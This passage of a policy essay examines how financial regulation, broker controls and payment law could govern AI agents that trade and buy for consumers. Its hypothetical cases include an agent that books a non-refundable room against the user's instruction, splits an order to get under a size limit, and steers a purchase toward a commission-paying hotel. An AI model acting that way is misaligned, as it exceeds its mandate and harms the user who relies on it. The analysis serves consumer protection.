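Next, the broker must have reason to believe that an investment is suitable for at least some investors, which requires understanding its risks and potential rewards. A broker that recommends a product without understanding it breaks the rule, even if the product does well.

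This step is harder for an AI agent, because a language model can write a convincing account of almost any company, even one it knows very little about. A provider could limit the agent to investments the provider has reviewed, as robo-advisers do, but then customers could no longer ask for a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Or the provider could test how well the agent researches unfamiliar companies and block the kinds of investment it researches badly. That would restrict the product less, but nobody has established what score would count as a reasonable basis.

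#### Fitting the investment to the customer

The investment must also suit the individual customer. A broad share fund may be sensible for someone saving for retirement in 30 years but a poor choice for someone who needs a house deposit in two. FINRA also requires the broker to have reason to believe that the customer can afford the commitment.

With the saver's answers, the agent could have recommended a savings account or short-term government debt. It might have pointed out that "grow this" conflicts with "I need it in two years", and asked which mattered more. At this step, an adviser's duty would probably have prevented most of the loss.

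In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) considers the objection that a fiduciary agent would override people's choices. He replies that the agent should act as an adviser, not a moral authority, so it could warn users about a risky choice and still help with it. For trading, this suggests that customers could insist on buying a particular option after a warning, but could not get the agent to pick risky options for them merely by asking for growth.

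#### Avoiding excessive trading

A series of trades may be excessive even if each trade is sensible on its own, so brokers must have a reasonable basis for believing that a series they recommend is not excessive for the customer. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) describes two measures of excessive trading that regulators and courts use.

The first is turnover, which is the value of purchases over a year divided by the average amount invested. Suppose an account averages $10,000 and the agent buys $120,000 of shares in a year, selling earlier holdings to pay for them:

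Turnover = $120,000 ÷ $10,000 = 12

The agent has in effect replaced the whole portfolio once a month. The second measure is the cost-to-equity ratio, which gives the return that the account must earn just to cover its costs. If the year's trading costs come to $2,400:

Cost-to-equity ratio = $2,400 ÷ $10,000 = 24%

The customer needs a 24% return to break even. According to FINRA, turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading, and this account meets both criteria.

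These levels are warning signs, and they can change with the customer's situation. Adjudicators have found turnover of 3.21 excessive for customers with conservative goals, and have found a cost ratio as low as 8.7% excessive. In another case, turnover of 9.6 was acceptable because the customers wanted to speculate and could afford to lose. Trading with a house deposit should be judged by levels near the cautious end of this range. Regulators also look for "in-and-out" trading, in which the broker sells investments, buys others and soon sells those too. This pattern alone can be enough to prove excessive trading.

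The cost measure may work less well for AI agents than it did for human brokers. The $2,400 in the example is 2% of purchases, which would be high for ordinary share trades on an app that charges no commission. If costs were 0.1% of purchases, turnover of 12 would cost only 1.2% a year, and the agent would need turnover of 200 to reach the 20% warning level. An agent could therefore trade very frequently without reaching that level, though the turnover measure would still detect it.

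Subscriptions could matter more than trading costs in small accounts. Robinhood's Agent Apps cost up to $30 a month, or $360 a year. That is 3.6% of a $10,000 account but almost 29% of the average agentic account of $1,250. Regulators might not count a data subscription as a trading expense, but a careful adviser would tell the customer it was a bad deal.

Turnover in Robinhood's agentic accounts appears high by this standard. By November, agents had traded more than six times the money in the accounts. If half of that was purchases and balances had been constant since May, annual turnover would be roughly seven. Much of the trading could have come from a few very active accounts, but a provider with an adviser's duties would have to identify them and find out whether their owners could bear the risk.

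### The UK's Consumer Duty as a middle course

The UK's Consumer Duty, enforced by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires more of financial firms than US law requires of a broker with a self-directed customer, but less than a fiduciary duty would. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Their products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and their communications must help customers make informed decisions.

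A British broker therefore has to consider more than whether it made a recommendation. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, advises UK firms to consider whether supporting customers' AI agents will deliver good outcomes. He also points out that a firm charging for each transaction has a reason to favour agents over people, because agents can trade around the clock. A broker could find from its records that inexperienced customers tended to lose money through agents, and then change the product or stop offering it to them. It would not necessarily have to learn each customer's goals, such as saving for a house.

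In July 2026, the FCA published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a review of AI in retail finance by one of its executive directors. It concludes that the Consumer Duty remains sound but becomes harder to apply as people hand over more decisions. The review describes a range of human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches it act within limits set earlier. The Duty works well while a person makes the decisions. But when an agent makes thousands of small decisions, consent given once at the start may not be enough. The firm may struggle to show that the customer understood them, and the customer may lose money before noticing a problem.

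The saver who let an agent trade without asking was an observer in this sense, so the Duty is hardest to apply when the saver needs it most. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), expects the FCA to leave the Duty unchanged but clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

The Duty also does not cover every company in the chain. It applies to firms that carry out regulated financial activities, and Mills warns that general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can shape people's financial decisions without clearly carrying out those activities. About 26% of UK consumers trust such tools for financial advice, and few realise they may have no formal route to compensation. Mills recommended that the FCA review the boundary of regulation within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. Until that boundary changes, a British saver whose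 agent was built by a company other than the broker might be able to hold the broker to the Duty but not that company.

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

Lawyers have argued for a decade about whether technology companies should owe fiduciary duties. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business like Facebook could hardly put users first without giving up its way of making money, which is to keep users' attention and sell it to advertisers.

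The conflict with shareholders is real but not unusual. A law that protects customers limits what directors may do to increase profits, just as a safety law does. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that companies in health care and finance already owe duties to patients or clients as well as to shareholders. Robinhood, for example, owes duties to both shareholders and the clients of its managed investment service. Robo-advisers have also operated under both duties, though some have broken their duty to clients.

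Khan and Pozen's argument about business models is harder to rebut, and its strength depends on how the provider makes money from the agent. A provider that earns commissions from sellers has a reason to steer users toward one hotel over another, while a provider paid by flat subscription has no obvious reason to. Robinhood has a similar conflict with its in-app agents, because it earns more when customers trade.

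Lange proposes that a company should eliminate such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it should neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect decisions, and if that also fails, it should stop the activity. Robinhood could eliminate much of its conflict by charging agentic accounts a flat fee and giving up the revenue from their trades. It could try to neutralise the conflict by not giving the staff who design the agents targets for trading revenue and by letting outsiders review their work.

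Lange thinks neutralising is harder for AI assistants than for human advisers, because developers may train a model on measures of the same engagement that earns them money. A broker's in-app trading agent may be an easier case, since one company trains the model and another earns the trading revenue. That would no longer hold if the broker tuned the agent using data on which behaviour earned the broker the most.

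Khan and Pozen also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across millions of users. ZwillGen describes a similar problem inside firms, where one human adviser might nominally supervise 10,000 accounts managed by AI but be unable to properly judge any single decision. Care is easier to check than loyalty at this scale. A regulator could calculate turnover for every account and check whether the agent had asked the customer when they would need the money. A biased choice can look reasonable on its own, but researchers can look for disloyalty by running the same purchase with and without a commission and comparing the results.

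A final worry is that the word "fiduciary" could take the place of stronger rules. A ban on commissions from sellers would handle the case of the saver's hotel more simply than a duty of loyalty, and would be harder for a company to argue its way around. Lange accepts that fiduciary duties should sit alongside other regulation. These duties also cover conflicts that lawmakers have not thought of, which matters for a product whose business model is still developing.

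### Which company would be the fiduciary?

Erickson places the duty of loyalty on the companies that design and deploy an agent, which answers the objection that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty. But this leaves open which company owes it. When a user connects Claude to a trading account, Anthropic is both developer and deployer. With Robinhood's in-app agent, OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model, while Robinhood builds the tools and interface. If that agent trades too much, either the model's developer or Robinhood could have caused it.

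Lange proposes that each company's duties should depend on what it controls. The company that sets the training objectives would owe loyalty in how it sets them, and the company that monitors and revises the system would owe care and good faith. For the in-app agent, Robinhood would have to make sure the agent asked about the house deposit, and the model's developer would have to avoid training the model to favour the developer's partners.

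This is a fair division of responsibility, but it would be hard for the saver to use. To claim against the right company, the saver would have to know where the fault arose, and the companies hold most of the evidence. A simpler rule would make the deployer answerable to the user for the whole agent and let the deployer recover money from the developer under their contract. Robinhood can negotiate with OpenAI more easily than its customers can.

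The duty is harder to apply to general-purpose assistants, because a provider such as Anthropic could say that it never undertook to manage anyone's savings. Lange would count a general-purpose assistant as a fiduciary once someone has used it for months and trusted it with personal information, which could include most regular users of chatbots. The "to the extent" test is narrower and seems better suited to money. Under it, Anthropic would owe no duty when Claude discussed shares with a user, but would owe one once Claude began choosing and buying them. Anthropic might respond by stopping Claude from placing trades, which would leave customers with fewer agents to choose from.

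When customers build their own trading agents, it is unclear which company, if any, would owe them an adviser's duties. Warner's June draft counts users who run their own agents as providers, so they would owe the duties to themselves. Lange leaves out models that people run on their own computers. People who build their own agents may be better able than most to protect themselves, but not everyone who copies a strategy they post online is.

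A broker still sees every order in these accounts, so it can calculate that an account has a turnover of 12 without knowing what the user typed, who built the agent, or which company trained the model.

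## The view that brokers and payment firms should run the controls

Every order that an agent places goes through a broker, and every card purchase goes through an issuer. Some people would therefore put the main duties on those firms, whoever built the agent. Regulators can already revoke a broker's licence. A broker also sees each order before it reaches the market and can refuse it, even while the customer is asleep.

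This approach also avoids a long argument about who counts as an adviser. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) predicts that the SEC may settle that question case by case, with years of litigation. Robinhood is a registered broker either way. But US law has not settled whether a company that only builds the connection between agents and the market is a broker.

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has argued for looking beyond human review. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, she said that people probably can't be expected to check everything an agent does, whether it is making purchases or trading. Her remark about the speed of agentic trading, which Adoni reported, came in the questions after the speech.

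Breeden also suggested that central banks explore kill switches and circuit breakers that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Circuit breakers pause trading when prices move too far. These guardrails wouldn't help the saver with the house deposit, because a $3,300 loss in one account doesn't move the market. Limits on single accounts and single orders come from older rules on automated trading, which differ among the United States, the European Union and India.

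### The US Market Access Rule

The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which is still in force, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or a similar trading system, or that give customers access to one. SEC staff confirmed in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule's checks cover all orders, whether a person or a computer enters them, so they apply whether or not an AI agent counts as an "algorithm".

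The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the broker to set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. Other checks cover legal compliance, such as blocking customers from trading securities they are restricted from trading. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

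These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". For example, a broker could not rely on a customer's agent to keep its own orders below $500. The broker may use an outside company's tools if that company is independent of the customer and the broker keeps control of the settings. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The financial checks protect the broker. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) describes their purpose as limiting the broker's own financial exposure. A saver who trades only with the $10,000 in the account could lose all of it at almost no risk to the broker. SEC staff expect brokers to consider a customer's financial condition and trading patterns when they set a threshold, but a broker can do that to check whether the customer can pay, without asking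 what the money is for.

The rule may not even require a limit on the saver's account. Retail brokers often send share orders to market makers, trading firms that fill the orders or pass them on. SEC staff say the rule doesn't cover a broker that reaches exchanges only through other brokers. The last broker in the chain has to comply, but its credit threshold applies to the retail broker as a whole, not to each of that broker's customers. The rule also leaves out futures, which agents can trade at Webull, and any cryptocurrency that is not a security.

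Compliance is uneven even among the firms the rule covers. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its December 2025 review of the industry, lists firms that set limits that were unreasonable for their type of business, left some order types out of their price checks, or relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked.

### The EU's rules on algorithmic trading

The EU regulates algorithmic trading under MiFID II, its main law on investment firms and markets, and a technical standard known as RTS 6. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026 by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains how ESMA expects national authorities to apply these binding rules. The briefing itself is non-binding.

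Trading is algorithmic if a computer decides whether to buy, when, how much, or any other detail of an order except where to send it. ESMA says this remains true when a person has to approve the order first. An agent that picks the saver's shares would meet the definition even with approvals switched on. A chatbot that only suggests a share would not, as long as the user decides the details and places the order by hand.

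A firm that trades this way must test its algorithms before using them and again after any material change. It must also run five checks before orders go out:

- A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range.
- A maximum order value limits the money in one order.
- A maximum order volume limits the number of shares or other units.
- A message limit restricts how many instructions the system can send.
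- An execution throttle stops a strategy that has repeated itself too many times.

ESMA expects these to be "hard blocks", which a trader can't override alone. It also recommends "soft blocks", which warn staff as an order gets close to a limit. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, and the firm must have a kill function.

Brokers would find it difficult to test personal agents. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier, but a broker whose customers connect Claude may not know when Anthropic has changed the model. Each customer's instruction is also, in effect, a new strategy, and a broker with 200,000 customers using agents could not test every one. It could test popular agents on a sample of instructions, including vague ones like "grow this".

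ESMA says a firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. A European broker that offered an agent inside its own app, in a product like Robinhood's, could not pass that duty to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Responsibility is less certain when customers bring their own agents. ESMA says that when one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is also trading algorithmically. If only one of them is an authorised investment firm, that firm is responsible. A broad reading would make the broker responsible for Claude's orders, since neither Anthropic nor the saver is an investment firm. But ESMA seems to have had professional traders in mind, and the briefing does not discuss retail customers' agents.

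MiFID II separately makes brokers responsible for clients who have "direct electronic access" to an exchange. That probably doesn't help the saver either, because EU law generally doesn't count customers as having this access if they can't control the timing of an order to a fraction of a second, and people using a trading app usually can't.

### India's rules for retail investors

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) wrote its framework specifically for ordinary investors. Its circular of 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, treats the broker as the principal and the company supplying the algorithm as its agent. Robinhood's terms do almost the reverse, making the customer responsible for what an outside agent does. SEBI does not require the supplier to hold a licence just to connect, but an exchange must accept the supplier and the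 broker must investigate it before giving it access.

The broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers. Every order from that algorithm carries an identifying tag, so investigators can trace a bad order and the exchange can shut down one algorithm without stopping the others. Brokers are solely responsible for monitoring their connections for prohibited activity and for handling customers' complaints. The saver therefore has one company to complain to, although handling a complaint does not necessarily mean repaying a loss.

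SEBI also lets a supplier and a broker share subscription charges and brokerage fees, but they must disclose all charges to the customer, and the broker must make sure the arrangement creates no conflict of interest. The US and EU trading controls described above have no similar rule about fees.

The framework has stricter requirements for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user can't see or reproduce. The supplier must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algorithm, and register it as a new algorithm if its logic changes. The circular doesn't mention agents built on language models, but they would seem to belong in this group. It is unclear what the research report would contain for a general-purpose assistant that invents a strategy when a customer asks for one.

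Investors who program their own algorithms must register them only if the algorithms exceed a set number of orders per second. That threshold makes sense for protecting an exchange from a flood of orders, but it does little to protect a saver, because an agent that places three bad trades a day would fall far below it.

SEBI first planned to start the framework in August 2025. SEBI (2025) later extended the deadline for all brokers to comply to 1 April 2026. Starting 5 January 2026, it also barred brokers that had missed earlier milestones from signing up new retail customers for the service.

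### Three limits on the house deposit

Suppose the saver's broker adds three automatic limits to the $10,000 account. It rejects any order above $2,000, blocks new purchases once the account has lost $300 in a day, and accepts at most three orders a day. These limits are stricter than the US rule requires for such an account.

The agent decides to buy shares in A, B and C, three small companies in the AI supply chain. The share prices stay flat on Monday and fall by 5% on Tuesday, after the agent's first order that day.

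| Day | Order | Loss so far that day | Orders already accepted that day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Buy $6,000 of A | $0 | 0 | Blocked: over $2,000 |
| Monday | Buy $2,000 of A | $0 | 0 | Accepted |
| Monday | Buy $2,000 of A | $0 | 1 | Accepted |
| Monday | Buy $2,000 of A | $0 | 2 | Accepted |
| Monday | Buy $2,000 of B | $0 | 3 | Blocked: three orders already |
| Tuesday | Buy $2,000 of B | $0 | 0 | Accepted |
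| Tuesday | Buy $2,000 of C | $400 | 1 | Blocked: loss over $300 |
| Wednesday | Buy $2,000 of C | $0 | 0 | Accepted |

Each limit works once, but by Wednesday the whole deposit is in three risky shares. Every accepted order passes all three checks, though none is suitable for someone who needs the money in two years.

The agent also bought its $6,000 of company A by splitting the order into three. ESMA warns about this and expects firms to check the combined size of split orders as well as each part. A broker could go further and cap each company at a fifth of the account, but the agent could then buy shares in five risky companies instead of three.

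The same limits would have blocked a better decision. If the agent had tried to put $9,500 into short-term government debt, which would have suited the saver well, the broker would have rejected the order as too large.

The daily loss limit is weaker than it looks because it stops new purchases but does not sell shares that are already falling. Even if it did, an account that lost $290 a day would never trigger it and would be down $3,480 after twelve trading days. The limit of three orders a day is also weak, since it allows 756 orders over 252 trading days. If half of them are $2,000 purchases, the agent buys $756,000 of shares in a year. On a $10,000 account, that is a turnover of about 76, compared with FINRA's warning level of 6.

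Limits designed for the customer would work better. To keep turnover below 6, the broker could allow less than $5,000 of purchases a month once the account was invested. It could also sell everything if the account fell to $9,000, which would limit the loss to about $1,000 unless prices dropped sharply overnight. But someone investing for retirement in 30 years may not want to sell after an ordinary 10% fall. To choose the right limit, the broker would have to ask when the customer needs the money, as it would under a duty of suitability.

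### Brokers' objections

Brokers say these duties would be costly and hard to carry out. Nauman Anees of ThinkMarkets told Adoni that any rules on AI would be difficult to implement and enforce. India's experience partly supports this, since SEBI delayed its framework by eight months in all, and by September 2025 most brokers still needed more time to change their systems. But some of the delay came from late rules, because the exchanges published the detailed requirements only ten days before the original start date and were still revising them in September.

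A more serious objection is that brokers have limited control over outside agents. A broker can see an agent's order but not necessarily the instruction behind it, and the broker didn't train the model. Carolan asks whether a firm that supports a particular agent might appear to approve of it, and so face legal or reputational harm if the agent fails. A broker might therefore worry that testing agents carefully will look like an endorsement. Regulators could reduce that worry by requiring a minimum test and stating that a pass is not a recommendation.

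A broker can limit an agent's orders without understanding the agent, because the broker runs the connection and decides which requests to accept. Robinhood, for example, could require the agent to simulate every order before placing it. Many brokers also have systems for checking order size and price, so adding a limit for agentic accounts should cost much less than testing every model. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer, told Adoni that "The AI did it" is no defence to inadequate surveillance.

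Good records would also help. Aristidou expects the first question in many disputes to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, including the original mandate, which version of the agent acted, and which warnings or blocks the broker applied. The broker can record its own warnings and blocks but would need the provider's help with the rest. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that brokers using AI agents consider how to track the agents' actions and restrict what they can do.

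Badly designed limits could also hurt customers. If the three-order limit applied to sales, an agent that had used three orders to buy shares in the morning could not sell them when bad news arrived in the afternoon. A kill switch cancels open orders but leaves the customer holding whatever the agent has already bought. Brokers should therefore apply most limits to purchases and make it easy for customers to sell by hand after disconnecting an agent.

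Very strict limits might push customers away from official connections. A customer could instead give an agent the account password and let it trade through the broker's website, where the broker might be unable to tell the agent's orders from the customer's. Robinhood advertised its connection as a replacement for such "workarounds or unofficial APIs". This is a reason to keep limits moderate and let customers raise some of them after a warning, but not all, because a customer who can raise every limit is not much better protected than one with no limits.

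US regulators have not said what they expect. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), House Democrats also ask whether the SEC has required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size. They requested answers by 31 July. The blog essay *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* reports finding no public reply as of 13 August.

### What a card issuer can check

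Card issuers can often set tighter limits than brokers, because a purchase usually has a clear purpose and a sensible price range. Besides capping spending, as Robinhood's card does, an issuer could restrict the type of shop and the date. It could let the saver's agent spend up to $600 at a hotel this week and nothing elsewhere, so that a faulty or hijacked agent could not use the card to buy a laptop.

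The card issuer's controls would still approve the overpriced hotel, because the charge would be from a hotel, below $600, and in the right week. The issuer would not see the cheaper rooms that the agent rejected or the commission that the hotel paid to the agent's provider. To catch the problem, the issuer would need the saver's instruction and a list of the alternatives, and few customers would want their card company to review every search.

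Breeden expects the biggest issues in agent payments to include how users consent, especially to several transactions at once, and who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent payments. The $600 limit caps the saver's loss on the hotel, but someone still has to decide whether the saver gets any of the lost money back.

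## The view that payment and consumer law should decide who bears the loss

When a thief uses a stolen card number, the card issuer refunds the customer. Nobody first has to show that the issuer was the customer's adviser or should have blocked the charge. Supporters of this view would handle AI agents the same way. A fixed rule would decide who bears a loss, and the companies could argue among themselves afterwards.

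US bank customers have had rules like this since Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were new. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, credits the act's limits on customers' losses with giving people the confidence to use electronic payments. Its members have to pay the refunds, so the praise carries some weight. The association also thinks the act's application to agents is uncertain.

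Rules about who bears losses can also make companies more careful. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of chip cards. The card industry made whichever party had not adopted chip technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud, which gave companies a strong reason to upgrade. Wagman suggests using a similar principle to decide in advance who pays for agents' mistakes, by asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

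### When US law treats a payment as unauthorised

Regulation E, which implements the 1978 act, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. It counts a payment as unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it "without actual authority" and the customer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes payments by anyone to whom the customer "furnished" a card, code or other means of access to the account (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021).

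The official commentary, reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives the example of a customer who lets a family member use the account. If the relative spends more than the two agreed, the customer bears the whole loss for any spending before they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission.

An AI agent is in much the same position as the relative. The law firm Goodwin concludes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that the law presumes a customer who gives an agent credentials has authorised its payments, even ones the customer never intended. Goodwin considers this largely settled between customers and banks, but sees more legal risk in disputes between customers and the companies whose agents make the payments.

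A customer might argue that software is not a "person", so the exception for people who were given access does not apply. That probably wouldn't help, because Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised only if a person other than the customer made it. If software is not a person, a court could decide that the customer made the payment using a tool.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps a cardholder's share of unauthorised charges at $50. However, a charge is authorised if the person using the card had "apparent authority", meaning the cardholder's behaviour made it reasonable to think the person had permission. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder responsible. A customer who gives an agent its own virtual card,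 as Robinhood's customers can, may face the same argument.

### How the UK and the EU divide the loss

Under UK and EU payment law, the bank must refund a payment the customer did not consent to, normally by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU when a card was lost or stolen, and can lose the refund entirely through fraud or gross negligence. Neither the UK nor the EU has an exact equivalent of the US exception for access that the customer handed over. This gives a British saver more room to argue that consent to one purchase did not extend to another, but sharing a password against the bank's terms could count as gross negligence.

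Agents also fit poorly with strong customer authentication, which requires customers to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. For most online payments, the proof must be linked to a specific amount and payee. A customer who has just asked an agent to find a hotel doesn't yet know the amount or the payee. Freshfields (2026) adds that payment firms must decide how to verify an agent and whether they can ensure that its payments match the customer's instructions.

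Open banking may offer a better model. It lets regulated companies start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. The bank refunds the customer for any unauthorised payment one of these companies makes, then recovers the money from that company if it was at fault. A similar rule for AI agents would let the saver complain to a familiar bank, and the provider would still pay for its mistakes.

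In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, HM Treasury acknowledges that the current UK payment rules predate AI and asks whether those on consent, authentication and liability need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters (2026). The government also plans to let the FCA write the authentication rules, which would make them easier to change.

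The EU's reform is further along but concentrates on fraud. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported that member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 22 April 2026. Online platforms where a fraud began will sometimes have to reimburse banks that have refunded the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Technology companies that support payments will also be liable, up to the value of the transaction, if they fail to support strong authentication, according to the lawyer's blog The Fine Print (2026). Lawmakers are therefore willing to make companies other than banks pay, but this liability would not apply to a provider whose agent passed every security check and then chose a bad hotel.

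### Four ways to lose money on a hotel

Suppose the saver asks an agent to book a refundable room near the station for next Friday, and gives it a card with a $600 limit. The table shows who would probably bear the loss if something went wrong. Prices in the UK column are in pounds.

| What goes wrong | US credit card | US debit card | UK credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $580 when a similar room costs $420 | Saver | Saver | Saver |
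| The agent books a non-refundable room | Probably saver | Saver | Unclear |
| A fake hotel tricks the agent into paying $580 | Issuer or the seller's bank | Depends on the card network's rules | Probably issuer |
| The hotel charges $580 for a $480 room | Hotel | Hotel | Hotel |

#### Poor value within the mandate

The saver has overpaid by $160, but payment law offers almost no remedy because the agent had permission to book and the hotel provided the room. In the UK and EU, customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so a saver whose agent bought an overpriced laptop could send it back. That right does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates.

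A less familiar UK and EU rule might help. It lets customers claim back a card payment within eight weeks if they authorised it without knowing the exact amount and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. If the saver consented by giving the original instruction, the exact amount was unknown. But if the agent's acceptance at the checkout counts as the saver's consent, the amount was known and the saver can't use the rule. In either case, someone who set a $600 limit would struggle to argue that $580 was unexpected.

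#### A purchase outside the mandate

The saver asked for a refundable room, but the agent booked a nonrefundable one, and the saver lost $580 when the trip was cancelled. The bank saw only a hotel charge below the limit. A US debit card customer is in the same position as someone whose relative ignored an instruction when using the card. A credit card customer has to overcome the argument that the agent had apparent authority.

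The provider was better placed than the bank to prevent this mistake, because its agent had the instruction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference that AI providers should bear such losses. Wagman points out that no rule currently establishes whether the user, the provider, the merchant or the payment firm bears the loss.

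A British saver who pays for the agent could also argue that the provider breached the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires a trader to provide a service with reasonable care and skill and stops it from using its terms to escape that duty. Booking a non-refundable room after the customer asked for a refundable one looks like a failure of care. The saver would still have to bring a claim against the provider, which is much more trouble than asking a bank for a refund.

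Card companies could offer protection without waiting for the law. In April 2026, American Express became the first card scheme to offer purchase protection for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* (2026). Other companies avoid much of the problem by requiring approval. OpenAI shelved its earlier checkout in ChatGPT, and in November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects such approvals to disappear, since an agent that needs them does little more than speed up checkout.

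#### A fraudster deceives the agent

If a fake hotel website tricks the agent into revealing the card number and a thief then uses it, the charge is unauthorised because the thief never had permission to use the card. The issuer therefore bears most or all of the loss.

The case is harder if the agent pays the fake hotel, because the saver gave it permission to pay for a room. A US credit card customer can still dispute the charge under Regulation Z, which counts undelivered services as a billing error. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, so a saver who used one would depend on Visa's or Mastercard's own dispute rules. A British credit card customer can usually claim from the issuer if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the purchase, provided it cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000.

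Bank transfers are riskier. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund up to £85,000 per claim to most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send money. The rule assumes that the fraudster deceived a person, so a bank might refuse to pay if only the agent was fooled. Experiments with shopping agents suggest that such cases will arise.

#### The merchant's mistake

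If a hotel charges $580 for a room it offered at $480, the customer can dispute the extra $100. Regulations E and Z both let customers challenge payments for the wrong amount, and the hotel should end up bearing the cost.

Deciding who bears the loss becomes harder when the hotel also uses an AI agent. The saver's agent might ask for a room with two beds and the hotel's agent might book two rooms, with no employee to notice. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may end up covering the losses from mistakes like this. In the UK, the hotel would have difficulty blaming its software, because guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) holds businesses responsible if the AI agents they use do something illegal.

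### What a signed mandate can prove

Many of these disputes depend on what the customer asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records this. When the customer is present, the merchant signs a list of the items and their prices, and the customer approves it with a digital signature. When the customer will be away, they sign the instruction in advance, including conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent can buy only when an offer meets those conditions. Changing either document afterwards would invalidate its signature.

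Visa's and Mastercard's programmes replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that only one registered agent can use and that can carry spending limits. Visa checks a payment against instructions the customer has confirmed. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, links the customer's identity, the instruction and the resulting purchase in a single signed record, and shows each company only the part it needs.

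Such a record would be most useful for the non-refundable room, since it would show that the agent ignored a condition. It would also settle the dispute over the hotel's $100 overcharge, because the hotel would have signed the lower price. It would help less with the fake hotel unless the payment scheme had checked who the seller was, because a fake hotel can sign documents too.

The record would not help the saver recover the $160 overpayment. As Wagman argues, a signature can't prove that an agent understood the user's preferences or was free of outside incentives. The record might even hurt the saver, because a signed instruction to book "a hotel under $600" is good evidence that the $580 charge was allowed. Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and the decisions the agent must ask about first. Few people will write all of that for one night in a hotel, so the agent would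 have to ask.

Proof of an agent's mistake does not guarantee a refund, either. Under Regulation E, customers bear the loss even when everyone agrees that the person they gave access to went beyond what they allowed. Such proof would therefore not help a debit card customer recover the money from the bank, though it would help in a claim against the provider. Visa added duties for agent platforms to its rules on 24 October 2026 but no separate dispute rules for agents' purchases, according to Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes. Mandates would decide who pays only if lawmakers or the card networks required a refund when an agent breached its mandate.

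### Consumer law and the company behind the agent

Consumer law is more useful for the hotel's commission, which payment law doesn't cover. *Agentic AI and consumers*, published by the UK regulator, the CMA, in March 2026, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It says that steering consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful, whether a person or an AI agent does it. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking consumer law, as the law firm Ashurst's *Free agent?* (2026) notes.

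After a CMA investigation, Expedia, Booking.com and four other hotel booking sites agreed in 2019 to tell customers when commissions affected the order of their search results. An agent that shows the saver only one hotel has more influence over the choice than a ranked list does, so the case for disclosure is stronger.

The March report also discusses a hypothetical agent that manages someone's shopping and finances. The report recommends that the agent disclose its incentives, ask for confirmation before high-risk actions and keep good records. It also calls for clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions, but doesn't specify which company should be liable. In October the CMA and three other UK regulators issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

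In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair practices even when a company has not lied. It must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the harm. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial. The saver could not reasonably have avoided the overpriced hotel without knowing about the commission or the cheaper rooms.

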